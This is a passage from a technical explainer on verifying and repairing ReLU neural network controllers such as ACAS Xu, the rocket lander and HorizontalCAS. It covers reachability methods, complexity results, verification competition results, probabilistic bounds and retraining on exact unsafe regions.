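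**Storing vertices avoids linear programs.** Before cutting a polytope, the algorithm has to find the lowest and highest values of zᵢ on it. If the polytope is stored as inequalities, finding each bound requires a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints. With 300 units, following a single piece through an ACAS Xu network can take 600 linear programs. A linear expression on a polytope always reaches its lowest and highest values at vertices, so if the algorithm stores the vertices, it can read off the smallest and largest of the stored values of zᵢ.

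In *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) also start from vertices and report that their exact algorithm outperformed earlier reachability methods on ACAS Xu.

### Star sets

The main alternative is the star set, which *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* covers. A star set describes points by a centre c, a list of direction vectors v₁, …, vₖ, and linear constraints on the amounts α₁, …, αₖ of each direction:

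x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, where Cα ≤ d

A layer's weights change only the centre and the directions, and a cut adds one inequality to the constraints. If the analysis starts with c = 0 and one direction for each input, the amounts α are the inputs. Tracing back then takes almost no extra computation. The algorithm adds the inequalities that define U, and the values of α that remain are the unsafe inputs.

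In the example, the star set for the bottom triangle has hidden values (h₁, h₂) = α₁(1, 0) + α₂(−1, 0), with α₁ and α₂ both between 0 and 1. The two cuts add α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, and the unsafe set adds α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0.75. These inequalities enclose the same triangle of area 1/64 as before, which we have now described without computing its vertices.

The number of inputs largely determines which representation is more efficient. A box with k inputs has 2ᵏ vertices but only 2k facets. The vertices are manageable for five or nine inputs, but the box for a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image would have about 10²³⁶. A star set could describe that box with only 1,568 inequalities. However, finding exact bounds with star sets requires solving linear programs, so the vertex method suits small controllers better than image recognition.

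### Networks that end in a hyperbolic tangent

The rocket lander's network ends in a hyperbolic tangent, which preserves the sign of its input, z. A rule that the engine must not point to one side is therefore a single linear inequality on z, so the analysis can stop at z, where the network is still piecewise linear.

Because the hyperbolic tangent always increases, the same method works for any fixed limit on a single output. For example, tanh(z) ≥ 0.5 exactly when z ≥ atanh(0.5) ≈ 0.549. It also works for comparisons between two outputs, because the larger z gives the larger tanh(z). It fails when a specification adds outputs. The flat boundary y₁ + y₂ = 1 becomes the curve tanh(z₁) + tanh(z₂) = 1, so U is no longer a polytope in terms of z.

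### How many pieces there can be

Each unit splits a polytope into at most two, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ polytopes, one for each on-off pattern.

Geometry rules out most of these pieces when there are few inputs. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, not eight, because the lines can't pass through every combination of sides. More generally, m flat boundaries in d dimensions make at most

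C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of m. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) uses the simpler form of this bound, under which the number of pieces grows no faster than mᵈ.

The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units and takes a five-dimensional input, so the formula gives at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with about 10¹⁵ on-off patterns. Each later layer can split every piece into at most that many again, so six layers give at most about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces. The formula reduces the count much less for the rocket lander, because its nine inputs allow more combinations. The maximum for its 100 units falls only from about 10³⁰ to about 10²⁸.

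Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give a general bound in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the number of linear regions grows no faster than nʰᵈ, which is polynomial in n when d and h are fixed. Adding inputs or layers raises the exponent, so it increases the bound far more than adding units to an existing layer.

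These ceilings are a poor guide to any one trained network on one small input box. The 2020 face-lattice study found 104 unsafe polytopes on one ACAS Xu network, not counting the safe pieces, which an exact method may also have to compute. To save memory, the method in the 2021 preprint by Yang and colleagues follows one piece to the output before starting the next. It drops a piece early if an over-approximation that takes little computation shows the piece is safe.

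### How hard the problem is for any method

The 2ⁿ figure is a worst case for one method. Another method might determine whether a network is safe without listing its pieces, so the figure does not show that every method needs exponential time.

Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that deciding whether any input in I leads to an output in U is NP-complete, and that it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains NP-hard when every unit is a ReLU.

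The question is in NP because a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The proof consists of the on-off state of each unit, plus a choice of one polytope if U has several. Once these are fixed, the network is linear and a single linear program confirms that a suitable input exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes this as the standard argument in the field. A "no" means that the network is safe, and no such proof is known for it.

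Wurm's paper also has a neat construction that shows the hardness. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause is something like "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes one input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the variable a, with input x, two pairs of ReLUs compute

a is true: 2 max(0, x − 1/2) − 2 max(0, x − 1)

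a is false: 2 max(0, 1/2 − x) − 2 max(0, −x)

At x = 1 these give 1 and 0, and at x = 0 they give 0 and 1. In between, at most one is above zero, so an input like 0.7 can't count as both true and false. Each clause adds its three values into a sum s and computes max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), which caps the sum at 1. The network's output is the total of these capped sums. With m clauses, it can reach m exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

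So a polynomial-time algorithm for the yes-or-no question would prove that P = NP. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has ruled it out. The result describes how the difficulty grows with network size, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to check. For example, Wurm's construction needs 299 units, about the size of an ACAS Xu network, for a formula with 30 variables and 89 clauses, and an ordinary computer can try all of that formula's roughly one billion assignments.

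Froese and colleagues went further and argued that listing the linear regions is close to the best any algorithm can do. Their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), though P versus NP remains open. The conclusion about listing regions may still be true, but their argument no longer supports it. The refutation also does not make verifiers faster today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

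Finding the whole unsafe input region can be much harder than answering yes or no. The 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues calls computing this region NP-complete, but the term strictly applies only to yes-or-no questions. Consider a layer of two units that computes

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2)

on inputs from 0 to 1. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the result into another such layer produces two peaks, a third layer produces four, and ten layers produce 512. If outputs of 0.75 or more are unsafe, this network of only 20 units has 512 separate unsafe intervals. Every further layer doubles the number, so any method that lists the intervals one by one needs exponential time, whether or not P = NP. Yet a single input, 1/1024, is enough to show that the ten-layer network is unsafe.

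Choosing new weights is even harder in the worst case. With fixed weights, the network is linear once the on-off pattern is known. If the weights are also unknown, they multiply one another from layer to layer, so a linear program can no longer solve the problem. Wurm shows that verification with uncertain weights is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for a network without ReLUs. Repair must also find a single set of weights that is safe for every input in the box.

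## Faster answers from bounds, counterexamples and probabilities

Exact analysis returns the whole unsafe input region, which is often more than anyone needs. Someone who wants to know whether a network is safe may be asking any of four questions:

- Does any input in the box violate the specification?
- Which inputs violate it?
- What share of the box do they fill?
- How likely is the controller to meet one of them?

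In the two-input example, where outputs of 0.75 or more are unsafe, the exact calculation gives the first three answers. The unsafe inputs form a strip that fills 9/64 of the square, or about 14%. The fourth answer depends on how often each input occurs. If every point is equally likely, the probability is also about 14%. If small values of x₁ are more common, with a density that falls linearly from 2 at x₁ = 0 to zero at x₁ = 1, the probability is 1/48, or about 2%.

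### Over-approximation with intervals

The quickest way to show that no input is unsafe is to compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. If this set does not overlap the unsafe output set, the network is safe. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

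The simplest version keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1, so the method bounds their sum y between 0 and 2, although its true range is 0 to 1. If the specification forbids only outputs above 1.5, the network is safe, but the interval bound can't prove it. The bound includes the case where h₁ and h₂ are both 1, which never happens because h₁ reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 0) and h₂ only at (1, 1). These errors build up from layer to layer.

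### ReLU relaxation and the V-zono filter

A better bound keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a unit's input z runs from l (below zero) to u (above zero), a linear relaxation replaces the kinked graph of max(0, z) with a band between two parallel lines:

uz / (u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. The band between them contains the whole graph, so the analysis can continue with one set instead of splitting it in two.

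Both units in the example have l = −1 and u = 1, so h lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bands gives

x₁ − 1/2 ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 1/2

The terms in x₂ cancel. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.5, which proves the network safe without any cuts. The lower limit, −0.5, is looser than the interval method's 0 because the band includes negative values that a ReLU never outputs.

Yang and colleagues use this band to speed up their exact method. A triangle would fit the ReLU more tightly, but the band is easier to store. Each relaxed unit doubles the number of vertices, because every vertex now has one copy at the top of the band and one at the bottom. Their format, V-zono, stores only the midpoint of each such pair, plus one vector for half the height of the band. In the example, the four corners of the square become these midpoints:

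(0.25, −0.25), (0.75, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (−0.25, 0.25)

Adding or subtracting the vectors (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25) at each of four midpoints gives 16 points. For a five-dimensional box and a layer of 50 relaxed units, 32 midpoints and 50 vectors represent about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ points. The algorithm can still easily compute the lowest value of a linear expression over all of them. It evaluates the expression at each midpoint, subtracts the absolute value of each vector's contribution, and takes the smallest result.

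Before the exact method cuts a piece at the next layer, the filter bounds the outputs that the rest of the network could produce from that piece. If the bound doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the algorithm drops the piece. With m units remaining, this can avoid creating up to 2ᵐ later pieces.

As the preprint describes it, the safety check reports a piece as unsafe if some vertex satisfies all the inequalities of the unsafe set, and as safe otherwise. Read literally, this can miss violations. For example, one unsafe set for the rocket lander is the quadrant where two outputs are both zero or more. A segment from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) has both ends outside the quadrant but passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is inside. A sound check discards a piece as safe only if the same inequality fails at every vertex. The preprint's formula treats one inequality at a time, as a sound check would, so the code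 may well be correct.

On the rocket lander, Yang and colleagues compared the method with and without the filter in 15 repairs, five for each of three networks. They report speedups of 3.6 to 6.8 times, with an average of 4.7, although their table lists one of 3.3. Peak memory fell by about 65%, from 36–49 GB to 13–17 GB. The speedup depended heavily on the network's weights. Repairs of one network ran about 6 to 7 times faster, while those of another with the same architecture ran less than 4 times faster.

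On HorizontalCAS, the filter made almost no difference. Across 11 repairs, the analysis took 128 seconds with it and 129 without, and memory stayed at about 5 GB. Yang and colleagues suggest that these analyses were too short to show a gain.

### Reluplex: looking for one counterexample

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, searches for an input that violates the specification instead of computing sets of outputs. If it proves that no such input exists, the network satisfies the specification.

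Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with a guess for all the variables and corrects them one at a time until they satisfy every equation and limit. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would compute from the input.

Consider the toy network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), with inputs from 0 to 1. Can its output be at least 0.5? The search goes like this:

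1. Every variable starts at zero. The output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The output now requires the first ReLU to output 0.5, but its input is still zero. Raise that to 0.5 too.
3. The first ReLU's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
4. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero, which is correct.

All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is the answer. The search found it without having to split the problem into "on" and "off" cases.

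Larger networks do need splits, but Reluplex delays them, splitting on a ReLU only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every variable, which often determines the state of other ReLUs without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the rest. In networks of 300 ReLUs, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property.

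This was a large advance in 2017. On eight simple test questions about two ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex answered each in 93 seconds or less. Given four hours per question, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. The ten safety properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks answered | Total time | Average per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 41 (4 more timed out) | 394,517 s | 2.7 hours |
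| φ2 | 36 | 82,882 s | 38 minutes |
| φ3 | 42 | 28,156 s | 11 minutes |
| φ4 | 42 | 12,475 s | 5 minutes |
| φ6 | 1 | 180,288 s | 50 hours |
| φ7 | None (timed out) | – | – |

Including the four properties left out of the table, the 166 completed checks took just over ten days of computing.

### Branch and bound

Today's fastest verifiers combine quick bounds with splitting. They over-approximate the network's outputs for the whole input box and stop if this proves the network safe or if a test point turns out to be a counterexample. Otherwise they split the problem in two and repeat the process on each half. A split can divide the input box or fix one ReLU as on or off. Smaller problems have tighter bounds, so most branches end long before the verifier reaches individual linear pieces.

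Even the crude interval bound is enough for the example once the square is split. Cutting it at x₂ = 1/2 limits h₂ to 0.5 in the lower half and h₁ to 0.5 in the upper half. In both halves y is at most 1.5, which completes the proof. A cut at x₁ = 1/2 would not have helped, because the bound in the right half is still 2. Much of designing these tools well is therefore choosing where to split.

The best-known tool of this type, α,β-CROWN, relaxes ReLUs with linear bounds and adjusts their slopes to make the result as tight as possible. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many branches at once. The verifier NNV applies its methods in order of increasing computation. According to Brix and colleagues, it tests sample inputs first, then tries increasingly tight over-approximations, and uses exact analysis only if those fail.

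### ACAS Xu in the verification competitions

The annual neural network verification competition allows 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu checks, or just under six hours in total. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three of the 13 tools solved all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

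| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 |

A tool receives a 150-point penalty if it gives a wrong answer or reports a violation without a valid counterexample, and earns 10 points for a correct answer. Vibecheck came second in the whole competition. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from their prompts.

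The five checks that Reluplex left undecided, φ7 and four cases of φ1, now take less than two minutes each. Reluplex found 36 violations and 130 proofs in 2017. If those verdicts are all right, the new results imply that the five undecided checks and the 15 that the competition added produced 11 violations and nine proofs.

GPUs explain part of the speedup, since all three tools with perfect scores ran on them. But nnenum solved 183 checks without one.

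*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. GPU-based branch and bound with linear bounds performed best in both 2025 and 2026.

ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes the best verifiers, so the 2026 competition also included ReluSplitter, a benchmark that rewrites existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, to make them harder to verify without changing the functions they compute. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its checks, while PyRAT solved 94. So how hard a check is depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself, and fast results on the original 45 networks may not carry over to retrained ones.

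### Measuring the unsafe region

A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for a network with one tiny fault as for one that fails on half the input box. Measuring how much of the box fails can start from the same bounds. They can show that some smaller boxes within it produce only safe outputs and that others produce only unsafe ones. The remaining boxes are mixed or undecided.

Suppose the square in the example is divided into an 8 by 8 grid and the limit is again 0.75. Apart from shared edges, the eight boxes in the right-hand column are entirely unsafe, two boxes next to that column are mixed, and the other 54 are safe. The unsafe region therefore fills between 8/64 and 10/64 of the square, and the true figure is 9/64. The eight unsafe boxes approximate the region from the inside, and all ten approximate it from the outside. A finer grid would narrow the gap between these bounds, but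 eight divisions per side already make 32,768 boxes with five inputs and 134 million with nine.

If the inputs can take only finitely many values, as with digital sensors, the size of the unsafe region is the number of unsafe inputs. Computing this number exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether any unsafe input exists, because a count of zero proves safety. The count doesn't show where the unsafe inputs are, but a list of unsafe boxes or polytopes does, and it also gives the region's size if the pieces don't overlap.

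Random sampling is much simpler. Yang and colleagues used it to track how the unsafe share of the input box shrank while they repaired HorizontalCAS networks. With 10,000 samples, an estimate of a 14% share has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points whether there are two inputs or nine. The number of inputs therefore isn't really an obstacle, although Yang and colleagues gave it as their reason for not using sampling for the rocket lander. Sampling fails when the unsafe region is very small. Even a million samples with no violation give only 95% confidence that the unsafe share is below about three in a million.

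### Probabilistic hulls

The same boxes can also answer the fourth question if each is weighted by its probability instead of its volume. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product with one factor for each input. For an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ that runs from a to b, the factor is

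½ [erf((b − μ) / √2σ) − erf((a − μ) / √2σ)]

where erf is the standard error function. If the inputs are correlated, the method rotates and stretches the boxes to match.

The method starts with one undecided box that contains nearly all the probability, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Sample points in it and divide it into smaller boxes, placing the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe samples.
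3. Bound the outputs of each smaller box and label it safe, unsafe or undecided.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability that the network is safe. One minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The samples only guide the cuts, so unlucky samples slow the method but don't make its limits wrong.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on φ2, the property about a distant, slow intruder. They compared their method with ProbStar, an earlier one that follows sets through the ReLUs. These are five of the results:

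| Network | Hulls: probability safe | Time | ProbStar: probability safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,6 | 98.47–100.00% | 47 s | 93.37–99.72% | 316 s |
| N2,2 | 92.41–99.16% | 241 s | 89.25–98.04% | 430 s |
| N3,1 | 92.33–97.21% | 190 s | 91.39–96.95% | 274 s |
| N3,7 | 92.36–99.99% | 386 s | 91.16–99.77% | 465 s |
| N5,3 | 97.34–100.00% | 81 s | 95.40–100.00% | 145 s |

The new method's hulls gave a narrower range than ProbStar, and did so faster, on all nine networks. Basic branch and bound, which always cut the longest side of a box, did not finish any of them within two hours. The time comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it ran on a GPU while ProbStar ran on CPUs.

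ProbStar did better on the upper limit, which was at least as tight as the hulls' on every network, so it identified at least as much unsafe probability. On N1,6 the hulls found essentially none, while ProbStar showed that at least 0.28% was unsafe. Both ranges are supposed to contain the true value, so combining them gives a better answer than either alone. For N2,2 the combined range is 92.41% to 98.04%.

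These ranges are still wide. The results for N5,3 are consistent with a network that never violates the property and with one that violates it on one input in 38. The rocket lander, which has nine inputs, was harder. In four tests, the hull method left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided, compared with 36% to 83% for ProbStar.

The paper also reverses φ2, saying it is violated when clear of conflict has the lowest score, whereas the original property is violated when it has the highest. The error is probably only in the text. In N1,6 the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and φ2 puts the intruder far away, so clear of conflict should nearly always have the lowest score. Under the printed definition, the network would therefore be unsafe almost everywhere, rather than safe at least 98% of the time as reported. If the code used the original φ2, the percentages measure behaviour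 that Katz and colleagues reported as acceptable.

The probabilities also depend on the chosen distribution. A bell curve around a point in the φ2 box describes noise in the inputs, not how often aircraft meet in that situation. Estimating the risk for real flights from these probabilities would require a model of traffic.

### What a repair can use

Repair needs two things from the analysis: a reason to stop and something to correct. The methods differ in which they provide:

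| Result | Can it end the repair? | Does it show what to correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation that misses the unsafe set | Yes | No |
| Over-approximation that overlaps it | No | Not reliably, since the overlap may be spurious |
| One counterexample | No | Yes, at one input |
| Exact unsafe region | Yes, if empty | Yes, everywhere |
| Estimated size of the region | No | No |
| Probability range with unsafe boxes | No, unless the undecided probability is zero | Yes, inside those boxes |

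Yang and colleagues chose exact analysis because an over-approximation alone cannot separate unsafe inputs from safe ones nearby. Correcting the whole overlap could change commands that were already right. Repairing one counterexample at a time avoids this problem but may take many rounds, each with another check. Fast verifiers shorten each round, which makes this approach more attractive.

How much a faster check would help depends on the controller. In the 11 HorizontalCAS repairs, reachability analysis took only 7% of the total 1,794 seconds. For one of the three rocket-landing networks, it took 70% of the total time.

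## Retraining a collision-avoidance network on its unsafe inputs

A program can use an exact unsafe region directly as training data by computing a safe output for each vertex of the region and training the network towards it. In 2022 Yang and colleagues did this for the ACAS Xu networks and obtained a verified network every time. How much the retraining changed each network's behaviour on other inputs is harder to determine.

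### Repair and minimal repair

Yang and colleagues define two problems. Given a network with weights θ that violates at least one of its safety properties, the repair problem is to find new weights θ′ with which the network satisfies all of them. The minimal repair problem is to do this while minimising the distance ‖θ′ − θ‖.

The plain definition of repair allows useless networks. A network that ignores its inputs and always gives strong left the highest score satisfies φ2, the property that clear of conflict must not have the highest score. Minimal repair is meant to rule out such networks, but the distance between weights is a poor measure of how much a network's behavior has changed. Doubling the weights and the constant that go into a ReLU and halving the weights that come out changes θ a lot without changing any output. A tiny change to the weights can also change the advisory on inputs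 where the top two scores nearly tie.

In practice, Yang and colleagues penalise errors on ordinary training data rather than minimising the weight distance. These errors are closer to what a user of the network cares about.

### The retraining loop

Each round of the loop goes as follows:

1. Compute the exact unsafe input region for every property. If all the regions are empty, stop.
2. Take the vertices of every unsafe piece, along with the network's output y at each one.
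3. For each vertex, find the nearest safe output ŷ, and move it slightly past the boundary of the unsafe set.
4. Retrain the network to reduce the sum of the distances ‖y − ŷ‖ over all the vertices.
5. Go back to step 1, or give up after 100 rounds.

Step 4 lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the training examples. Minimal repair uses a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = α · (distance of the unsafe vertices from safety) + β · (error on ordinary data), with α + β = 1

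Finding the nearest safe output is easy when the unsafe set is a single polytope, because the shortest path out is perpendicular to one of its faces. Suppose clear of conflict has the highest score, 0.30, and strong right is next at 0.26. In the nearest output that satisfies φ2, both scores are 0.28, which is a distance of about 0.028 from the original output.

A union of unsafe polytopes is harder to handle, because the shortest way out of one can lead into another. Under φ8, either clear of conflict or weak left must have the lowest score. Suppose the scores are 5 for clear of conflict, 6 for weak left, 1 for weak right, 2 for strong left and 7 for strong right, so that weak right wins. The shortest way out of that polytope sets clear of conflict and weak right both to 3, but then strong left wins with 2, which φ8 also forbids. The next round's check would find the new violation, so the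 error would add extra rounds but would not lead to a false proof.

### The loss on the two-input example

In the two-input example, outputs of 0.75 or more are unsafe, and the exact calculation gave three polygons with ten vertices between them. Six of these lie on the boundary y = 0.75 and add nothing to the loss. The other four are the corner (1, 0), which belongs to both the right and the bottom polygon, and the corner (1, 1), which belongs to both the right and the top one. The output at both corners is 1, so each appearance adds 0.25:

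loss = 4 × 0.25 = 1.00

Earlier methods used only the largest distance, which is 0.25 here. Yang and colleagues prefer the sum because the vertices are spread over the whole unsafe region and so give more information about its shape. As a side effect, a fault that crosses many of the network's kinks adds more to the sum than an equally large and severe fault on a single piece, even though the kinks are unrelated to danger.

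Multiplying both output weights by 0.74 brings the loss to zero, since the highest output is then 0.74. Replacing the network with one that outputs 0.7 everywhere also brings the loss to zero. The loss doesn't measure whether the network keeps its behaviour on the 55/64 of the square that was already safe. Plain repair protects those inputs only by starting from the original weights, taking small steps and stopping at the first safe network. Yang and colleagues therefore use a low learning rate (step size) of 0.001 and warn that a larger one could disturb safe behaviour.

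### Thirty-five ACAS Xu networks

Yang and colleagues did not have the original training data, so they sampled inputs evenly from the whole input space and labelled them with the original networks' outputs. They used 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points for each network. Plain repair does not use the training points.

For comparison they ran ART, or abstraction refinement-guided training, which uses over-approximated outputs instead of exact ones. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, describe a version that splits the input box into smaller boxes during training ("refinement") and one that doesn't. "Agreement" in this table is the share of test points at which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original:

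| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Repair on exact unsafe regions | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Minimal repair on exact unsafe regions | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

On average, plain repair changed the advisory at 13 of the 5,000 test points, and ART with refinement changed it at about 190. Even the worst network from exact repair had far fewer changed advisories than ART's average.

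The gap between plain and minimal repair is much less convincing. It amounts to four or five test points per network. Minimal repair was also tried with six settings on each network (two learning rates and three choices of α and β), and the table uses the best of the six. Plain repair used one setting for all 35 networks. Picking the best of six results could produce a gap of that size by itself.

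Exact analysis was competitive on time for 33 of the networks and very slow for the other two:

| Method | 33 regular networks, mean (range) | N1,9 | N2,9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 71 s (67–100 s) | 66 s | 72 s |
| ART with refinement | 89 s (85–90 s) | 85 s | 90 s |
| Repair on exact unsafe regions | 66 s (7–230 s) | 7,173 s | 3,635 s |

N1,9 took two hours and N2,9 took one. Their properties, φ7 and φ8, cover much larger input boxes than the others, so the exact method has far more pieces to compute. ART's time hardly changes because it works with a limited number of boxes, regardless of how many linear pieces each box contains.

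The two slow networks are also the most interesting, since the other 33 appear to have only the acceptable φ2 violations. N2,9 contradicted the lookup table, so a good repair has to change some of its advisories. The published agreement figures cover all 35 networks together, so they don't show how repair affected N2,9.

### ART and the cost of loose bounds

ART checks safety during training. It computes bounds on the network's outputs over an input box, then takes the largest distance from any output within those bounds to the allowed set, which Lin and colleagues call the correctness loss. A loss of zero proves the network safe. The bounds are differentiable almost everywhere with respect to the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce this loss together with the error on training data.

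The worst output within the bounds may be one that the network never produces. In the two-input example, intervals give y an upper bound of 2, although its true maximum is 1. Training therefore has to remove a correctness loss of 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, when the true maximum would give a loss of only 0.25.

To see what that costs, suppose training can only multiply the output by a factor w. The bound on y and the true maximum both shrink by that factor, and training must continue until the bound falls below 0.75:

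| Bounds on y | Upper bound before training | w must be below | Resulting true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals on the whole square | 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Intervals on two halves (cut at x₂ = 1/2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervals on an 8 by 8 grid | 1.125 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the loosest bounds, training shrinks every output by more than 62%, although 25% would have been enough. Splitting the square removes most of this excess, which is why ART refines its boxes. In each round, ART halves the 200 boxes with the largest correctness loss, cutting each along the input where this seems likely to reduce the loss most. It builds up to 5,000 boxes before it starts changing the weights. ART's bounds on ACAS Xu are tighter than plain intervals, but their errors still accumulate over six layers.

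Lin and colleagues applied ART to the 36 networks they counted as unsafe and also to the nine that were already safe. Mean agreement with the originals was 96.10% on the unsafe networks and 96.25% on the safe ones. Removing faults can't explain the lost agreement, because the safe networks had no faults to remove and lost nearly as much. Without refinement, ART failed to produce a provably safe network in one of the nine cases where the original already met its safety properties.

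The loose bounds are probably the main cause of the loss, because minimal repair also used a sample of 10,000 points and kept 99.83% agreement. Some of the loss could still come from retraining on so few points, given the five-dimensional input space. When Yang and colleagues tracked agreement during training, it dropped quickly at the start under ART, in some runs to below 20%, and then recovered. They suspect that ART first makes the network safe with a large change and then relearns the original behaviour from the data. On N2,1, ART also visibly changed the outputs for φ3 and φ4, which the original network already satisfied.

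### Accuracy as agreement with a faulty network

Both groups call their agreement figures "accuracy", which is misleading. The labels come from the original network, so the original scores 100% however many faults it has. If a repair corrects a wrong advisory at a test point, the repaired network's accuracy goes down. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call test sets from the unsafe networks "unauthentic", so they measured their method's effect on accuracy using the nine safe networks.

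The test points rarely fall where the networks violate a property. The box that φ1 and φ2 share is so small that only about one in 5,000 random points lands in it. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* gives direct evidence from ART's test sets. At run time, its method replaces any output that violates a property, but it changes the winning advisory only if the property requires it. The corrected networks still scored 100%, so no test point lay where a property required a different advisory.

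The agreement figures therefore measure side effects, not whether the advice got better. Exact repair left the networks almost unchanged on random inputs, but ART didn't. Where the original and repaired networks disagree, the repaired one isn't necessarily wrong, since the original was itself an approximation. Checking which is right would require the unpublished lookup table.

Random inputs also include relatively few close encounters, which matter most. Distances in the input space run to more than nine nautical miles, so at most about one test point in nine has the intruder within one nautical mile. Side effects confined to close encounters could easily go unnoticed in an average of 99.74%.

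Agreement also counts only the winning advisory, and the other scores may matter. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* describes ACAS Xu as averaging the scores over all the states that are consistent with imperfect sensor readings, and then choosing the advisory with the best average. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the lowest score wins:

| | State A | State B | Average |
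|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weak left, before repair | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Weak left, after repair | 10.5 | 9 | 9.75 |

The advisory with the lowest score in each individual state is the same before and after the repair, so agreement is 100%. But the system's choice changes from clear of conflict to weak left. In a system that averages like this, even a repair for φ2 that never changes the lowest score could change how the aircraft flies.

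### HorizontalCAS and accuracy against the real table

HorizontalCAS avoids the labelling problem because its lookup tables are public. In their 2021 preprint, Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks on this data. All had accuracy above 94%, measured as agreement with the tables' advisories, but 11 violated at least one of three properties.

This loop differed slightly from the later one. It added unsafe vertices with corrected outputs and safe vertices with unchanged outputs to the training data, then continued training as before. It stopped only when the network was safe and its accuracy met a threshold, 93% in this experiment.

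Retraining made all 11 networks safe. Nine needed two or three rounds and less than a minute. N2,6 took 11 rounds and about eight minutes, and N1,7 took 14 rounds and 18 minutes. Fixing one property never broke another, probably because the three input boxes are far apart. Accuracy rose in ten of the 11 networks, by up to 2.25 percentage points, and fell by 0.31 points in the other.

Repair itself may not have made the networks better, because the loop also gave them more training on the original data. Christensen and colleagues later trained closer copies, which shows that these networks had plenty of room to improve. Separating the two effects would require training the same 11 networks for the same number of extra epochs without the unsafe vertices, and the preprint reports no such run. The results do show that the network can learn the corrections without getting worse at its main task,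 but the corrections may not have been desirable, since two of the three properties are backwards as printed.

### SpecRepair and repair from single counterexamples

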